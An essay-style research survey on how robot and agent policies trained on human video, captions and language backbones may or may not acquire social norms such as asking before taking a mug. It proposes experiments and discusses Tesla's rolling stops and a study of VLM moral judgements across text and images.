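A video generator learns to follow text by training on clips paired with descriptions, which developers increasingly have language models write. In *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) describe assembling a million hours of video of human activity. They began with a few keywords, expanded the list, and used it to search video platforms and the wider web. After filtering the results for visible, meaningful action, they had a language model help write captions, motion descriptions, and activity labels.

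Text therefore influences such a collection through keywords, which determine which activities anyone looks for, and captions, which determine which part of a clip the words refer to. Deng and Zhou's definition of useful footage includes people coordinating with one another but excludes passive video in which human movement is incidental. Footage of somebody waiting quietly for a colleague to return could easily be excluded by mistake.

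*Ego-CEVR* (2026), which trains a robot policy partly on first-person video, applies a simpler filter. Its video pretraining uses only clips that come with a language instruction, so it leaves out anything people do that no one has described.

Other filters are based on movement instead of words, and they may matter more for norms. Ma and colleagues slid a 32-frame window, about one second long, over their footage and marked the window inactive when the hands hardly moved. They trimmed inactive stretches from both ends of each clip and discarded the clip if fewer than 70% of its windows were active. A ten-second clip in which someone holds still for four seconds in the middle, waiting for an answer, would probably be discarded. DreamZero's developers also removed idle movements from their robot data. Cutting long still passages makes sense for teaching skills, because they add little, but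 waiting and holding back are among the few visible signs of restraint.

Captions can also be used to measure variety. Ma and colleagues used one dataset's captions to count 62 tasks in a narrow 100-hour selection and 2,288 in a broad one of the same length. They found that extra hours helped robots more when the number of tasks and scenes grew too. A developer could use the same method to check that a collection contains enough borrowing and queueing, but only if the captions record them, and a caption like "picks up mug" doesn't show whether the mug was borrowed.

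### Three systems with human video at their core

GR00T 2, DYNA-2 and Open-HumanWAM all rely mainly on first-person human video, but in very different amounts. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learned from eight times as much as Open-HumanWAM, and Dyna Robotics (2026) claims that DYNA-2 learned from twenty times as much. Ma and colleagues built two models. HumanWAM-Vanilla was pretrained for control on human video alone, while HumanWAM-Goal also learned from robot recordings.

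| System | First-person human video | Robot recordings in pretraining | Where text enters | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 | 402,730 hours | 23,500 hours | Instruction; optional reasoning model | Press accounts of NVIDIA's results |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1 million hours | None | Unclear | Company announcement |
| HumanWAM-Vanilla | 50,000 hours | None | Instruction; captions; a video generator that takes text | Paper by Ma and colleagues |
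| HumanWAM-Goal | About 45,900 hours | About 14,600 hours | As above, with a goal image added | Paper by Ma and colleagues |

Dyna Robotics says that DYNA-2 trains on "pure video". In the same announcement, it describes a model that predicts both the next frame and the next action, so "pure" seems to mean that the pretraining contained no robot recordings. It is unclear from the phrase whether the clips had captions or whether the model started from a generator that had already learned from text. Without that information, we could infer little about the origin of norms, even from a million hours of video.

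It's also unclear how well a robot could learn to act from video without any labels. When Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on 1,000 hours of human video and had it predict only the frames, it later succeeded in 13.0% of trials with unfamiliar backgrounds. Having it also predict the people's hand movements, for about half of the footage, raised this to 34.8%. In this design, the model apparently needed movement labels before much of what it learned from the video could help the robot act. If the same holds for conduct, the part of the network that predicts frames might learn a norm visible in the footage without that norm affecting the robot's actions.

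Open-HumanWAM provides the best evidence that more human video makes robots more capable. As pretraining grew from 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, success in fully randomised simulated scenes rose from 21.5% to 42.9%. On real robots, adding the human video to a fixed set of robot recordings raised average success across 20 unpractised tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%. But the additional footage also came with more captions and hand-movement labels. Because text and video increased together, the results don't show how much each contributed to the gains.

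Ma and colleagues added goal images because instructions in words often don't specify how the objects should end up. A picture of the mug on the user's table is more precise than "fetch the mug", but it gives even less information about conduct, because the table looks the same whether or not the robot asked first.

GR00T 2 uses a reasoning model to plan longer jobs. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports that GR00T 2 assembled toy vehicles from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with this model, and in 71 to 84 without it. The reasoning model can also mark on the camera image where to grip an object and where to put it. These marks raised success on short tasks that involved moving objects from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another.

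A norm could affect the robot's actions in the same way. If the reasoning model recognised that one mug belonged to someone, it could put the mark on a shared cup instead, and the WAM would move the arm there without receiving any text about ownership. The robot's respect for ownership would then come from the text-trained reasoning model, even though a video model controlled every movement.

### Naming an act and approving of it

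DreamZero's text encoder evidently handles the names of objects and actions well enough for the robot to act on them. After training on thirty minutes of recordings from a new robot, covering eleven tasks with one short description each, the system could still follow instructions about objects it had not seen in training, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. It could also attempt actions missing from its robot data, including shaking hands, where its average task progress was 59.2%. Handshakes have social norms, such as when to offer one and how hard to squeeze, but the robot shook hands because someone told it to, and the score doesn't measure whether it followed those norms.

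Approval is harder to pass on. The encoder's vectors for "borrows the mug" and "steals the mug" very likely differ, since the two verbs appear in different contexts in text, but the generator will use that difference only if it helps to predict the footage. Clips described as stealing may show quick hands and a glance over the shoulder, so given the prompt "steals the mug", the generator could predict furtive movement. Even if the encoder preserves the disapproval associated with "steals", it could therefore affect the video as a style of movement. A language model with suitable post-training can treat the word as a reason to refuse, whereas a video generator has learned to treat it as a description of what to show.

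Captions can still change what a robot does even when the text doesn't mention manners. A dataset might have 100 clips of someone taking a mug from an occupied desk, with the person asking first in 60 of them. If every caption says "takes a mug", a model that fits the data well will forecast asking about 60% of the time when it receives those words.

Now suppose the footage stays the same, but the captions mention the asking in 54 of the 60 clips where it happens. The plain caption then covers 6 clips that show asking and 40 that don't, so it leads to asking only 13% of the time. If the captions for the same footage instead mentioned the failure to ask in 36 of the 40 clips without asking, the plain caption would cover 60 clips with asking and 4 without, and it would lead to asking 94% of the time.

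These numbers are invented, and a real model would distinguish less sharply between captions. But they suggest that carefully describing considerate behaviour in captions can mean users have to request it. Captions, whether written by people or models, rarely mention what doesn't happen, so the 13% case seems more realistic than the 94% one. A developer could counter this by labelling clips as considerate or inconsiderate and always requesting the considerate kind, much as π0.7's developers always request the highest quality.

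### Varying the moral wording of a caption

An experiment could separate naming from approval by changing only the moral part of the text. Researchers would give a video model the same first frame of the occupied desk and the same random noise, then vary the instruction:

- "Take the mug from the desk."
- "Take the mug from the desk, which is fine."
- "Take the mug from the desk, which is wrong."
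- "Take the mug from the desk, which is tidy."

The last version controls for the effect of adding any words. People who haven't seen the instructions would watch the forecasts and note whether the hand takes the mug, hesitates or leaves it alone. If "wrong" changed the forecasts no more than "tidy" did, the text would be conveying the act but no judgment of it. If "wrong" produced a hastier or more secretive grab, the model would be treating the word as a description of the act. Only a clear rise in forecasts that leave the mug alone would suggest that disapproval works as a reason for restraint.

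This would be much easier than physical testing, because no robot arm has to move. It's best to use a model whose movements follow its forecasts, as DreamZero's mostly do, and to repeat some trials on the robot.

The experiment shows how a finished model responds to moral words, but not whether it learned a norm from them. To test that, researchers could adapt the blue-mug test to captions and train two copies of a generator on the same clips. One copy's captions would call it rude to take a mug from an occupied desk, and the other's would describe the act neutrally. If the first copy avoided taking mugs from occupied desks more often when told only to take the mug, a video model would have learned a norm from text.

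The published evaluations of DreamZero and Open-HumanWAM can't stand in for these experiments, since they score task progress and success.

### World models that contain a language model

The argument about the text encoder depends on the encoder never seeing the scene, but some newer world models work differently. The Decoder reports that in Cosmos 3, one transformer analyses the scene and a second uses that analysis to produce video or movements. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a summary written for language models, describes Cosmos 3 as a single model for physical reasoning, world generation and action generation. According to the machine-written summary of NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, robot policies made from Cosmos 3 keep the whole architecture.

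In such a policy, the reasoning part could recognise that the mug belongs to someone and pass this on before the forecast begins. A norm learned from text could then affect the arm's movement much as it would in a VLA, with the same risk that the movement-producing part doesn't act on it. *Beyond VLAs* argues for world models on the grounds that a VLM doesn't learn what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it. The reasoning part may still be needed for questions such as whether the gripper should close.

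Developers also combine the two from the other direction, by teaching a VLM-based policy to predict the future. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, added future prediction to a policy built on Qwen3-VL-2B. Their policies predicted how a separate vision network would represent the coming frames, rather than the frames themselves. That network can have learned from text. SigLIP, for example, learned by matching images to captions, while DINOv3 learned from images alone. Predicting either network's representations improved task success in every design the team tried, and DINOv3's helped more when conditions differed from training. Language-trained targets therefore offered no advantage for physical skill. The ranking might be different for norms, since a caption is more likely to describe whether a mug is in use than how far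 it is from the gripper.

DreamDojo, another NVIDIA world model, takes motor commands instead of instructions and generates a video of their effects. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that it learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video. In place of captions, it used "latent actions", codes that the system infers from the change between frames. But DreamDojo builds on Cosmos, so text may have influenced its starting weights. It also doesn't choose what to do. It could predict that the colleague will look annoyed, but another component would have to count that annoyance against taking the mug. If that component is a VLM, the norm again comes from a text-trained network.

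### How far the claim about language backbones extends

The claim that norms come mainly from the language-model backbone doesn't hold as stated for robots designed like DreamZero, because their backbone is a video model. Their text encoder has a narrower role than a VLA's language model. It encodes which act the robot should perform, but it receives no images, so it can't detect when that act is out of place. Any norm not stated in the prompt would have to come from what the video network learned.

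The norm could still come from text, because the video network learned from clips that someone found by keyword search and described in captions, which a language model may have written. How much the network's behavior depends on those words is unknown. One could find out by training three versions of the same generator on the same clips, one with detailed captions, one with only verbs and objects, and one with no captions, then comparing their forecasts for the two desks. All three versions would need goal images instead of instructions.

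When a reasoning model directs the WAM, the evidence on planners applies again, including their tendency to break norms that they can follow once someone describes the scene. GR00T 2 would be convenient for testing the planner's influence because it runs both with and without a reasoning model. Infobae reports that NVIDIA has promised to publish the weights in December 2026. Outside researchers could then place one mug on an occupied desk and an identical one on a shared shelf, and ask the robot for a mug. If it chose the shared one only with the reasoning model switched on, the norm would have come through the planner. They could confirm this by moving the planner's mark to the mug on the desk and checking whether the arm followed.

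## What video teaches about conduct without a language model

Without captions, planners or text encoders to supply language, an agent would have to learn its norms from the footage itself. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly how well video models recognize interactions between people. They have also tested agents trained mostly on footage, but largely for skill.

### How well video models see social situations

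*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* describes a test that needs no words. The researchers showed 245 participants three-second clips of two people interacting, three at a time, and asked them to focus on what the people were doing and pick the odd one out. They used 49,484 choices among 250 clips to estimate how similar people find each pair of clips.

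The same test works for a model because it turns each clip into a vector, and clips that people group together should have nearby vectors. The score, R², is roughly the share of the variation in people's judgements that the distances between the model's vectors account for. Because people's judgements are noisy, the researchers estimated that a model could be expected to score at most 0.213. They also tested language models, using written captions instead of the clips.

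| Model | What it receives | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best caption model (a version of MPNet) | Captions | 0.134 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Captions and frames | 0.128 |
| CLIP's image encoder, trained with captions | Frames | 0.127 |
| Best video model (X3D-M) | Video | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2, trained on video without captions | Video | 0.087 |
| V-JEPA 2 after training on people's judgements | Video | 0.172 |

The language models' lead is narrow. Only one of the 22 caption models beat X3D-M, and several did far worse. The captions also gave the language models an advantage, because people wrote them after watching the clips. Someone who writes that friends are boxing for fun has already worked out that the fight isn't serious. The test therefore compares a human viewer plus a language model with a video model alone, and a robot at work would not have human-written captions.

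The last row of the table matters more for agents without language. The researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on human judgements of 200 clips, changing under 2% of its weights, and tested it on the other 50. Its score doubled and passed that of the best caption model. In a related model, V-JEPA 2.1, the variation explained by both the model and the captions rose from 0.03 to 0.11, while the variation explained only by the model rose from 0.02 to 0.04. So the model mostly gained information that captions also contain, plus a little that they don't. When the researchers trained it to copy the similarities between captions instead, it reached only 0.123, compared with 0.165 after training on human judgements.

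A network can evidently learn to group social scenes much as people do without any language input, but a million hours of footage weren't enough. It also needed people's judgements. Developers could collect judgements about conduct in the same way, for instance by asking people which of two clips shows the more considerate person. That would give a pure-video agent some information about approval, which raw footage mostly lacks.

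*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared more than 350 models. It used the same 250 clips but asked people to rate each one, for example on how far apart the two people were and whether they were communicating. A language model reading captions best predicted every social or action rating, while image models best predicted ratings of distance and of whether people faced each other. In brain scans of four people watching the clips, video models predicted activity better than image models did in several regions that respond to movement, bodies and interactions. Language models were not the best predictor in any region, which suggests that captions leave out some of what people see.

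Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured the language models by asking for descriptions of the "actions and interactions" in each clip. They also found that shuffling the words of the captions made little difference to most ratings, so the language models were probably relying on words such as "talking" more than on who did what to whom. That may be enough to rate a clip, but it wouldn't be enough to judge manners, because "he asks before he takes it" and "he takes it before he asks" contain the same words.

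### Why seeing an interaction is not yet a norm

Much of what people perceive in these clips comes from simple geometry. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) estimated the positions of 45 body joints for each person in the clips, which gives 270 numbers. They then reduced these to twelve numbers that describe each person's position in space and the direction they faced. The twelve numbers predicted people's ratings almost as well as the full set, with the correlation falling by 0.03 on average. Leaving out depth lowered the correlation by 0.29.

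Adding the twelve numbers to existing vision models improved their predictions by 0.15 on average for whether people were communicating, and by 0.29 for whether they faced each other. The second gain is expected because facing direction is one of the inputs, but the first suggests that most vision models fail to extract social information in the footage. Qin and Isik also point out that many of the relevant perceptual abilities appear in infancy and in other primates, so language can't be necessary for them in general.

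A robot needs this kind of perception to follow many norms. It has to recognize that two people are talking to avoid walking between them, and distinguish a queue from a few people standing around to join it. But two robots could perceive the same conversation equally well, and one could go around the speakers while the other walked between them. A norm adds an expectation about what to do, which a rating of distance or communication doesn't include.

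The geometry also leaves out facts that norms depend on. Two people facing each other at arm's length with a mug between them might be in identical positions whether one is lending the mug, returning it or taking it without permission. Qin and Isik averaged the joints over each clip, which removes the order of events, so taking the mug before asking would look much like taking it after. They expect that judging motives and intentions requires more than pose.

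Video models may detect some social information in movement. A simple classifier using V-JEPA 2.1's vectors sorted interactions between moving shapes into friendly, neutral and adversarial with 81% accuracy after the model was trained on human judgements, up from 55% before. The shapes had no faces or bodies, so the classifier must have relied on their movement. However, the classifier had learned from 400 labelled examples, and a model that can recognise one shape hindering another won't necessarily avoid hindering others itself.

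### Agents that learn from recorded actions

Training an agent to act from video requires a record of what the person in the footage did, but ordinary recordings don't come with a list of key presses or joint movements. For FDM-1, Standard Intelligence trained a second model to infer the actions from the screen, using 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors supplied with the actions labelled. This model uses later frames as well as earlier ones, because copying a sentence may leave no visible trace until someone pastes it. The company used it to label its large collection of recordings, and FDM-1 learned from these to predict the next key press or mouse movement from what came before.

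The equivalent of the colleague's mug might be a colleague's paragraph in a shared document. If people in the recordings usually leave a comment instead of deleting the paragraph, FDM-1 could learn to do the same, because commenting would be the more likely next action. But comments are made of words, and predicting the next key press as someone types "Would you mind if I cut this?" is very close to predicting the next letter, which is how a language model learns. Although FDM-1 contains no language model, part of its training teaches it to write, and the transcripts add more language. The company measured typing, memory, mouse control and computer-aided design, so it's unclear whether the model picked up any etiquette.

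In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used a different source of action labels. Some video-game players display a picture of their controller on screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team trained a network to read these pictures and collected 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. The resulting agent, also called NitroGen, uses the design of NVIDIA's GR00T N1 without its language encoder, so it can't follow instructions in words. It chooses 16 actions at a time from a single frame.

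NitroGen still has an image encoder shaped by text, SigLIP 2, which belongs to the caption-trained SigLIP family. The vectors the agent acts on may therefore separate a guard from a villager partly because captions used different words for them. Removing the language encoder stops instructions from reaching the agent but doesn't remove the effect of those captions.

The selection of footage also makes restraint harder to learn. When Magne and colleagues trained on everything, the agent too often predicted doing nothing, so they kept only stretches where the player was pressing something at least half of the time. This left 55% of the data. Like the filter on Open-HumanWAM's footage, this would tend to remove anyone who stands still to let someone pass. The agent also sees only one frame, so it can't tell how long it has waited for its turn.

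In tests on an action game missing from its pretraining data, pretraining improved NitroGen's success in combat by 52% relative to a model trained from scratch. For tasks specific to that game, the improvement was only 5%. Norms might show the same pattern, with widespread ones such as not walking into people transferring more easily than the customs of one office. This is a guess, because the tests covered combat, navigation and game mechanics, and success in combat is very weak evidence about manners.

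### A robot arm with no words in its training

V-JEPA 2 comes closer to removing text altogether. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, pretrained a video encoder on more than a million hours of web video and a million images, without captions. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict what its own encoder would make of the hidden parts. In simplified form, the loss is

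L = ‖ P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the full clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Only the hidden parts count towards the loss. Since the network predicts vectors instead of pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. This might help it concentrate on what people do, but it might also lose small cues such as steam from a cup.

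The encoder learned a good deal about what people commonly do, which is the kind of knowledge a descriptive norm is built from. With a small classifier on top, it did 44% better in relative terms than the previous best result at predicting what someone in a kitchen would do next. However, the task covered ordinary cooking steps and did not test courtesy.

To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, together with the recorded positions of the arm. They used no task descriptions, rewards or labels for success. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives a picture of the goal instead of an instruction. It imagines the results of many possible movements and chooses the sequence a that minimises

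D(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

where s is the arm's current state, z is the encoded camera image, z_goal is the encoded goal picture and P is now the robot's predictor. The arm carries out the first movement and then plans again. Assran and colleagues attached a language model to V-JEPA 2 for answering questions about video, but the robot version doesn't use it. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore appears to meet the definition of a pure-video agent.

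The planner's way of choosing movements leaves little room for norms. D(a) measures only how close the predicted scene comes to the goal picture, and that picture doesn't show whether the robot asked first. Because the arm plans over a fixed number of steps, pausing to ask would usually score worse. Even if the encoder had learned from a million hours of video that people ask first, the planner wouldn't score asking any better.

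A developer could change this by minimising D(a) + λN(a), where N(a) measures how unusual the predicted events would be in human video and λ sets its weight. The arm would then tend to reach its goal in ways people commonly use. It would also copy people's bad habits, and N(a) would have to distinguish a rude movement from one that merely looks odd because a robot is making it.

### Norms of walking and driving

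Walking may be a better place to look for norms learned from video, because good conduct on a pavement often shows in the walker's path. For example, people stop at red lights and curve around others to give them space. In *CityWalker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a navigation policy on more than 2,000 hours of city-walking video from the web. They used visual odometry to calculate the walker's path from how the view shifts between frames, then trained the policy to predict the next five steps. They also experimented with driving video.

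CityWalker's goals are coordinates from a navigation service, so it needs no instructions. Its frozen image encoder, DINOv2, learned from images without captions. CityWalker's training therefore appears to make it another pure-video agent, and it learned from people doing what the robot is supposed to do. Liu and colleagues give norms, including obeying traffic signals and keeping a suitable distance from others, as a reason for their approach.

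Their offline test doesn't measure whether the policy follows those norms. They steered a four-legged robot through New York by remote control and recorded its path, using six hours of the data for further training and nine for testing. The main score is the angle between the direction the policy predicts and the direction the robot took, reported separately for situations such as crossings, crowds and people close to the camera.

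A policy can score well at a crossing and still walk into traffic. If the operator crosses on green and the policy predicts the same direction, the error is zero, and it would be just as small if the policy predicted that direction on red too. While the operator waits, the robot hardly moves, so its direction is nearly meaningless. Liu and colleagues note that the angle is noisy for short movements and also measure distance, which could detect some failures to stop. But their "crossing" category includes any frame with a detected traffic light, whatever its colour, so its average mixes scenes where the robot should cross with scenes where it should wait.

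A more direct test would show the policy the same crossing, with the same cars and pedestrians, under a red light and under a green one, and count how often the predicted path enters the road. Comparing a policy trained on the web video with one trained only on data from the remote-controlled robot would show whether the video of people made the policy more likely to wait. It might have made the policy less likely to wait, if many of the people filmed cross on red.

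Following norms on the street also depends on kinds of social perception that vision models are weak at. In Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions*, Leyla Isik, who co-wrote both the model comparison and the pose study, gives the example of telling whether two people are talking or about to cross the street. A car should usually slow down if they are about to cross, but not if they are talking.

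FDM-1 has also driven a car, after training on less than an hour of additional driving data. In the published test of its predictions, its only options were steering left, steering right and doing nothing. The test therefore measures whether it can take a corner, but not whether it would yield to a pedestrian.

Some navigation systems might learn from both walking paths and written explanations of them. To separate the two influences, researchers could train one copy on the paths alone and another on the same paths with the explanations, then test both on the paired crossings. A third copy, trained on the paths with equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the architecture, would control for the effect of extra text.

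### Writing and speech inside the footage

An agent without a language model can still learn from language, because people speak and write in front of cameras. The table separates text that developers supply from writing that appears in the footage. Its entries for signs and subtitles are likely but not documented.

| Agent | Text or text-trained parts supplied by developers | Writing in the frames | Source |
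|---|---|---|---|
| FDM-1 | Transcripts | Most of what is on a screen, including text as people type it | Standard Intelligence |
| NitroGen | An image encoder trained with captions | Livestream chats and game menus | Magne and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | None described | Signs, labels and subtitles | Assran and colleagues |
| CityWalker | None described | Street signs and shopfronts | Liu and colleagues |

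How much an agent learns from such writing depends on whether it can read it. FDM-1 almost certainly can, since Standard Intelligence tested its video encoder on transcribing text and designed it to keep small print legible. NitroGen shrinks each frame to 256 by 256 pixels, which would blur most chat messages. V-JEPA 2 uses similarly small frames for most of its training, which rewards reading only where the writing helps predict the rest of the picture.

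Speech could matter more. V-JEPA 2's training footage includes many tutorials, in which people often explain what they are doing and why, but the model processes only the images. An agent that also processed sound would sometimes hear "excuse me" before someone squeezes past, or "that's mine" after someone takes a mug. Rebukes like the second are among the clearest evidence of injunctive norms that a recording can contain.

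If an agent learned from a sign that people should queue on the left, the norm would come from language, even though the words arrived as pixels. So whether a robot needs a language model to learn norms is a different question from whether it needs language at all. An experiment could separate the two by training copies of the same agent on footage with the writing blurred and the sound removed. Magne and colleagues already covered the on-screen controller so that NitroGen couldn't read the answers from it, and the same technique would work for signs and subtitles.

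### What a robot's text-based manners imply for pure-video agents

Suppose researchers established that considerate VLAs owe their conduct mainly to text. It would be tempting to conclude that agents trained only on video will be inconsiderate. The argument would run as follows:

1. Some VLAs act considerately.
2. They do so mainly because of what their language backbones learned from text.
3. A pure-video agent has no such backbone.
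4. Therefore, a pure-video agent won't act considerately.

The evidence for the first premise is thin, since most tests of VLAs measure task completion, and the policies in *HazardArena* showed little restraint without special training. The second premise is unproven because the best evidence concerns planners that respond in text. The third is true by definition, though a pure-video agent's footage may still contain some language.

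Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises support only a weaker claim, that a VLA's good conduct is no evidence that an agent trained only on video would behave well, because that agent lacks the language model that produced the conduct. The VLA's dependence on text doesn't show that video can't teach the same norm, because the VLA may already have learned the norm from text.

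A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose that people in the footage ask before taking a mug in 90% of the relevant scenes, and that p is the probability the agent gives to asking. With the usual loss for predicting one of two outcomes, the average training signal on the agent's internal score for asking is proportional to

0.9 − p

An agent that starts at p = 0.5 gets a signal of 0.4 and moves towards asking. But an agent that has already reached p = 0.9 through text gets no signal on average, so the footage changes nothing. A removal test would then show no effect of video, although the same video could have taught the norm to an agent trained without text.

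This explanation works best for a VLA whose knowledge from text already controls its movements. If the backbone can express the norm in text but the arm doesn't follow it, p may still be low for the action itself, and training on video of people asking could raise it. Whether text makes video unnecessary depends on how much the backbone's knowledge affects the arm's movements.

Evidence that a VLA had learned to ask from video would also not show that a pure-video agent could learn it from the same footage. The language backbone may have helped the VLA recognise that the mug belonged to somebody. Without that recognition, the footage would show people asking at some times and not others, for no apparent reason. Testing whether video alone is enough requires an agent trained without text, ideally as part of the four-agent comparison.

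Such an agent can't state a norm, so asking whether it knows one requires another method. The nearest equivalent is whether it expects people to follow the norm, which researchers could measure from its prediction errors without building a robot. They could show V-JEPA 2 the beginning of a clip, hide the ending and calculate how far its prediction lies from what happened. Let e(take, owned) be the error when someone takes a colleague's mug without asking, and define the other three cases in the same way. The useful quantity is

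[e(take, owned) − e(ask, owned)] − [e(take, shared) − e(ask, shared)]

The comparison with shared mugs is necessary because asking and taking differ as movements, and one may be harder to predict. If the result is clearly above zero across many pairs of clips, the model predicts asking more strongly when the mug belongs to somebody than when it is shared. That would be good evidence that it had learned a descriptive norm from video, provided the owned and shared mugs differed in nothing else that could affect the prediction. A result near zero would be harder to interpret, since the model might have failed to detect the signs of ownership, or its training footage might have contained too little borrowing.

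## When text and video teach different norms

An agent that learns from both text and video can learn conflicting norms. Text may state a rule that people on film break. Traffic law, for example, requires drivers to stop at stop signs, but many filmed drivers roll through them. A single model may also judge a situation one way when it is described in writing and another way when it is shown in a picture. In a robot with several parts, a planner may endorse one action while the policy carries out another.

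All three problems can make an agent's manners look inconsistent, but they need different remedies. When the sources disagree, somebody has to decide which norm the agent should follow. When a model's judgement depends on the medium, or its planner and policy diverge, the system may already contain the right norm but not act on it.

### Stop signs and the drivers who roll through them

The rolling stop, or "California stop", is common but largely illegal, as Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* explains. The descriptive norm is to roll, while the injunctive norm, at least under the law, is to stop.

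In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. According to InsideEVs, he said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, because it learns to imitate human drivers from video. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that he also said barely 5% of drivers come to a complete stop, and that a colleague corrected the figure to 0.5%.

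The 0.5% is the share of drivers who stop completely at every stop sign, but a network learns from individual stops. If every driver stopped fully at 60% of signs, independently each time, only 0.6% would stop fully at ten in a row. Most stops in the footage could therefore be complete, and we can't infer from the 0.5% how often they are, or that a faithful imitator would roll through almost every sign.

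Tesla also selected which of its customers' driving to train on. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in a passage quoted by the blogger Greenspun (2023), describes a planner project that had analysed 10 million frames of customers' video by early 2023. The team used only driving in which people had handled the situation well. Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The team was selecting for good driving in general, so this doesn't establish that Tesla had to seek out full stops in particular.

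The grades reflected the approval of people who were picturing a pleasant ride, which added a standard distinct from both law and habit. A passenger may well give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction, so a clip could earn a high grade and still show a traffic offence.

An earlier Tesla recall is easy to confuse with this case. In 2022, the company recalled 53,822 vehicles over a "rolling stop" function that let them pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour under certain conditions, according to the regulator's report as quoted by The Brake Report. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, one software release had introduced the function and another would disable it. Tesla had deliberately built the drivers' habit into its software. Written instructions can therefore carry a descriptive norm too, so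 it would be wrong to assume that they always reflect the law and that footage always shows people breaking it.

A separate recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) lists several faults, including failure to stop completely at stop signs. Both recalls came before the demonstration of version 12, so neither is evidence that learning from video made a car roll through a stop sign.

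It is also unclear whether a machine should follow the human norm at all. Teslarati, relaying Isaacson, mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy habits such as creeping at stop signs. People might reasonably object to a product that does this at every junction, even if they would forgive a neighbour for it.

Language models may not help much with that distinction. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, used an older study in which people had judged some behaviours differently depending on whether a human or a robot performed them. GPT-4 mostly gave both the same score. The differences between its desirability scores for humans and robots had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the differences in people's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings.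 GPT-4 is now old, but the problem is general, because text and video both record mainly how people treat people. A robot could therefore learn the wrong norm even where the two agree.

### The same dilemma in words and in a picture

A picture can change the same model's moral judgement even when the facts stay the same. To measure this, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Simulation for *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. The program generates dilemmas as text and as pictures in the style of a computer game. One dilemma is the trolley problem, in which saving one group of people from a runaway trolley means sacrificing another.

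The dilemmas draw on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some set two of these against each other, while others, like the trolley problem, trade some people's lives for others'. Each of the 23 dilemmas comes in eight versions, because the program can independently switch three features on or off:

- whether the person deciding causes the harm by direct physical force
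- whether the harm is a means to the goal or a side effect
- whether the person deciding benefits.

The dataset has 84,240 samples. In 2,105 of them, only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost varies, from 1:10 to 10:1. Another 71,895 vary a single characteristic of the people or animals involved, such as age or profession. The remaining 10,240 are trolley problems that vary several characteristics and the numbers together.

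Six VLMs answered yes or no to the dilemmas in three modes. In text mode, the model reads a short description. In image mode, it sees a picture showing the scene and the written dilemma. In caption mode, it first describes that picture and copies out the writing in it, then decides using only what it wrote.

Image mode differs from text mode in two ways. It adds detail, such as a background and the characters' appearance, and it delivers everything through the vision encoder. Either could explain why a model chose differently in the two modes. Caption mode helps separate these explanations by keeping the extra detail but delivering it in words. A difference between text and caption modes suggests that the detail mattered, while a difference between caption and image modes suggests that the use of the vision encoder did.

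In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of choosing to act was about 0.1 when acting would save one life for every ten lost, and about 0.6 when the ratio was reversed. In image mode, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted in text mode and nearly always acted in image mode, again regardless of the ratio. For most models, caption mode gave results close to those of text mode, so extra detail alone doesn't explain the difference between text and image modes.

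Yang and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how two of the features affected the models' choices. The table gives the estimates in log odds. A negative number means the feature made a model less likely to act, and a positive number means more likely.

| Feature | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means to the goal | LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
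| Harm is a means to the goal | GPT-4o mini | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| The one deciding benefits | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

The detail added by captions made both models somewhat less reluctant, but most of the change came when the image replaced the caption. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, moving from text to caption accounts for 0.18 of the shift and moving from caption to image accounts for 0.30. For LLaVA, the figures are 0.12 and 0.51.

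The gap isn't inevitable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as sensitive to the number of lives with pictures as with text. Qwen3-VL-32B was also more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

### How much the picture itself explains

A model might fail in image mode because it can't read the text in the picture, so Yang and colleagues had each model copy the text out. On the dilemmas that vary the number of lives, LLaMA-3.2-90B's copies matched the original almost perfectly (99%), so misreading can't explain its flat response.

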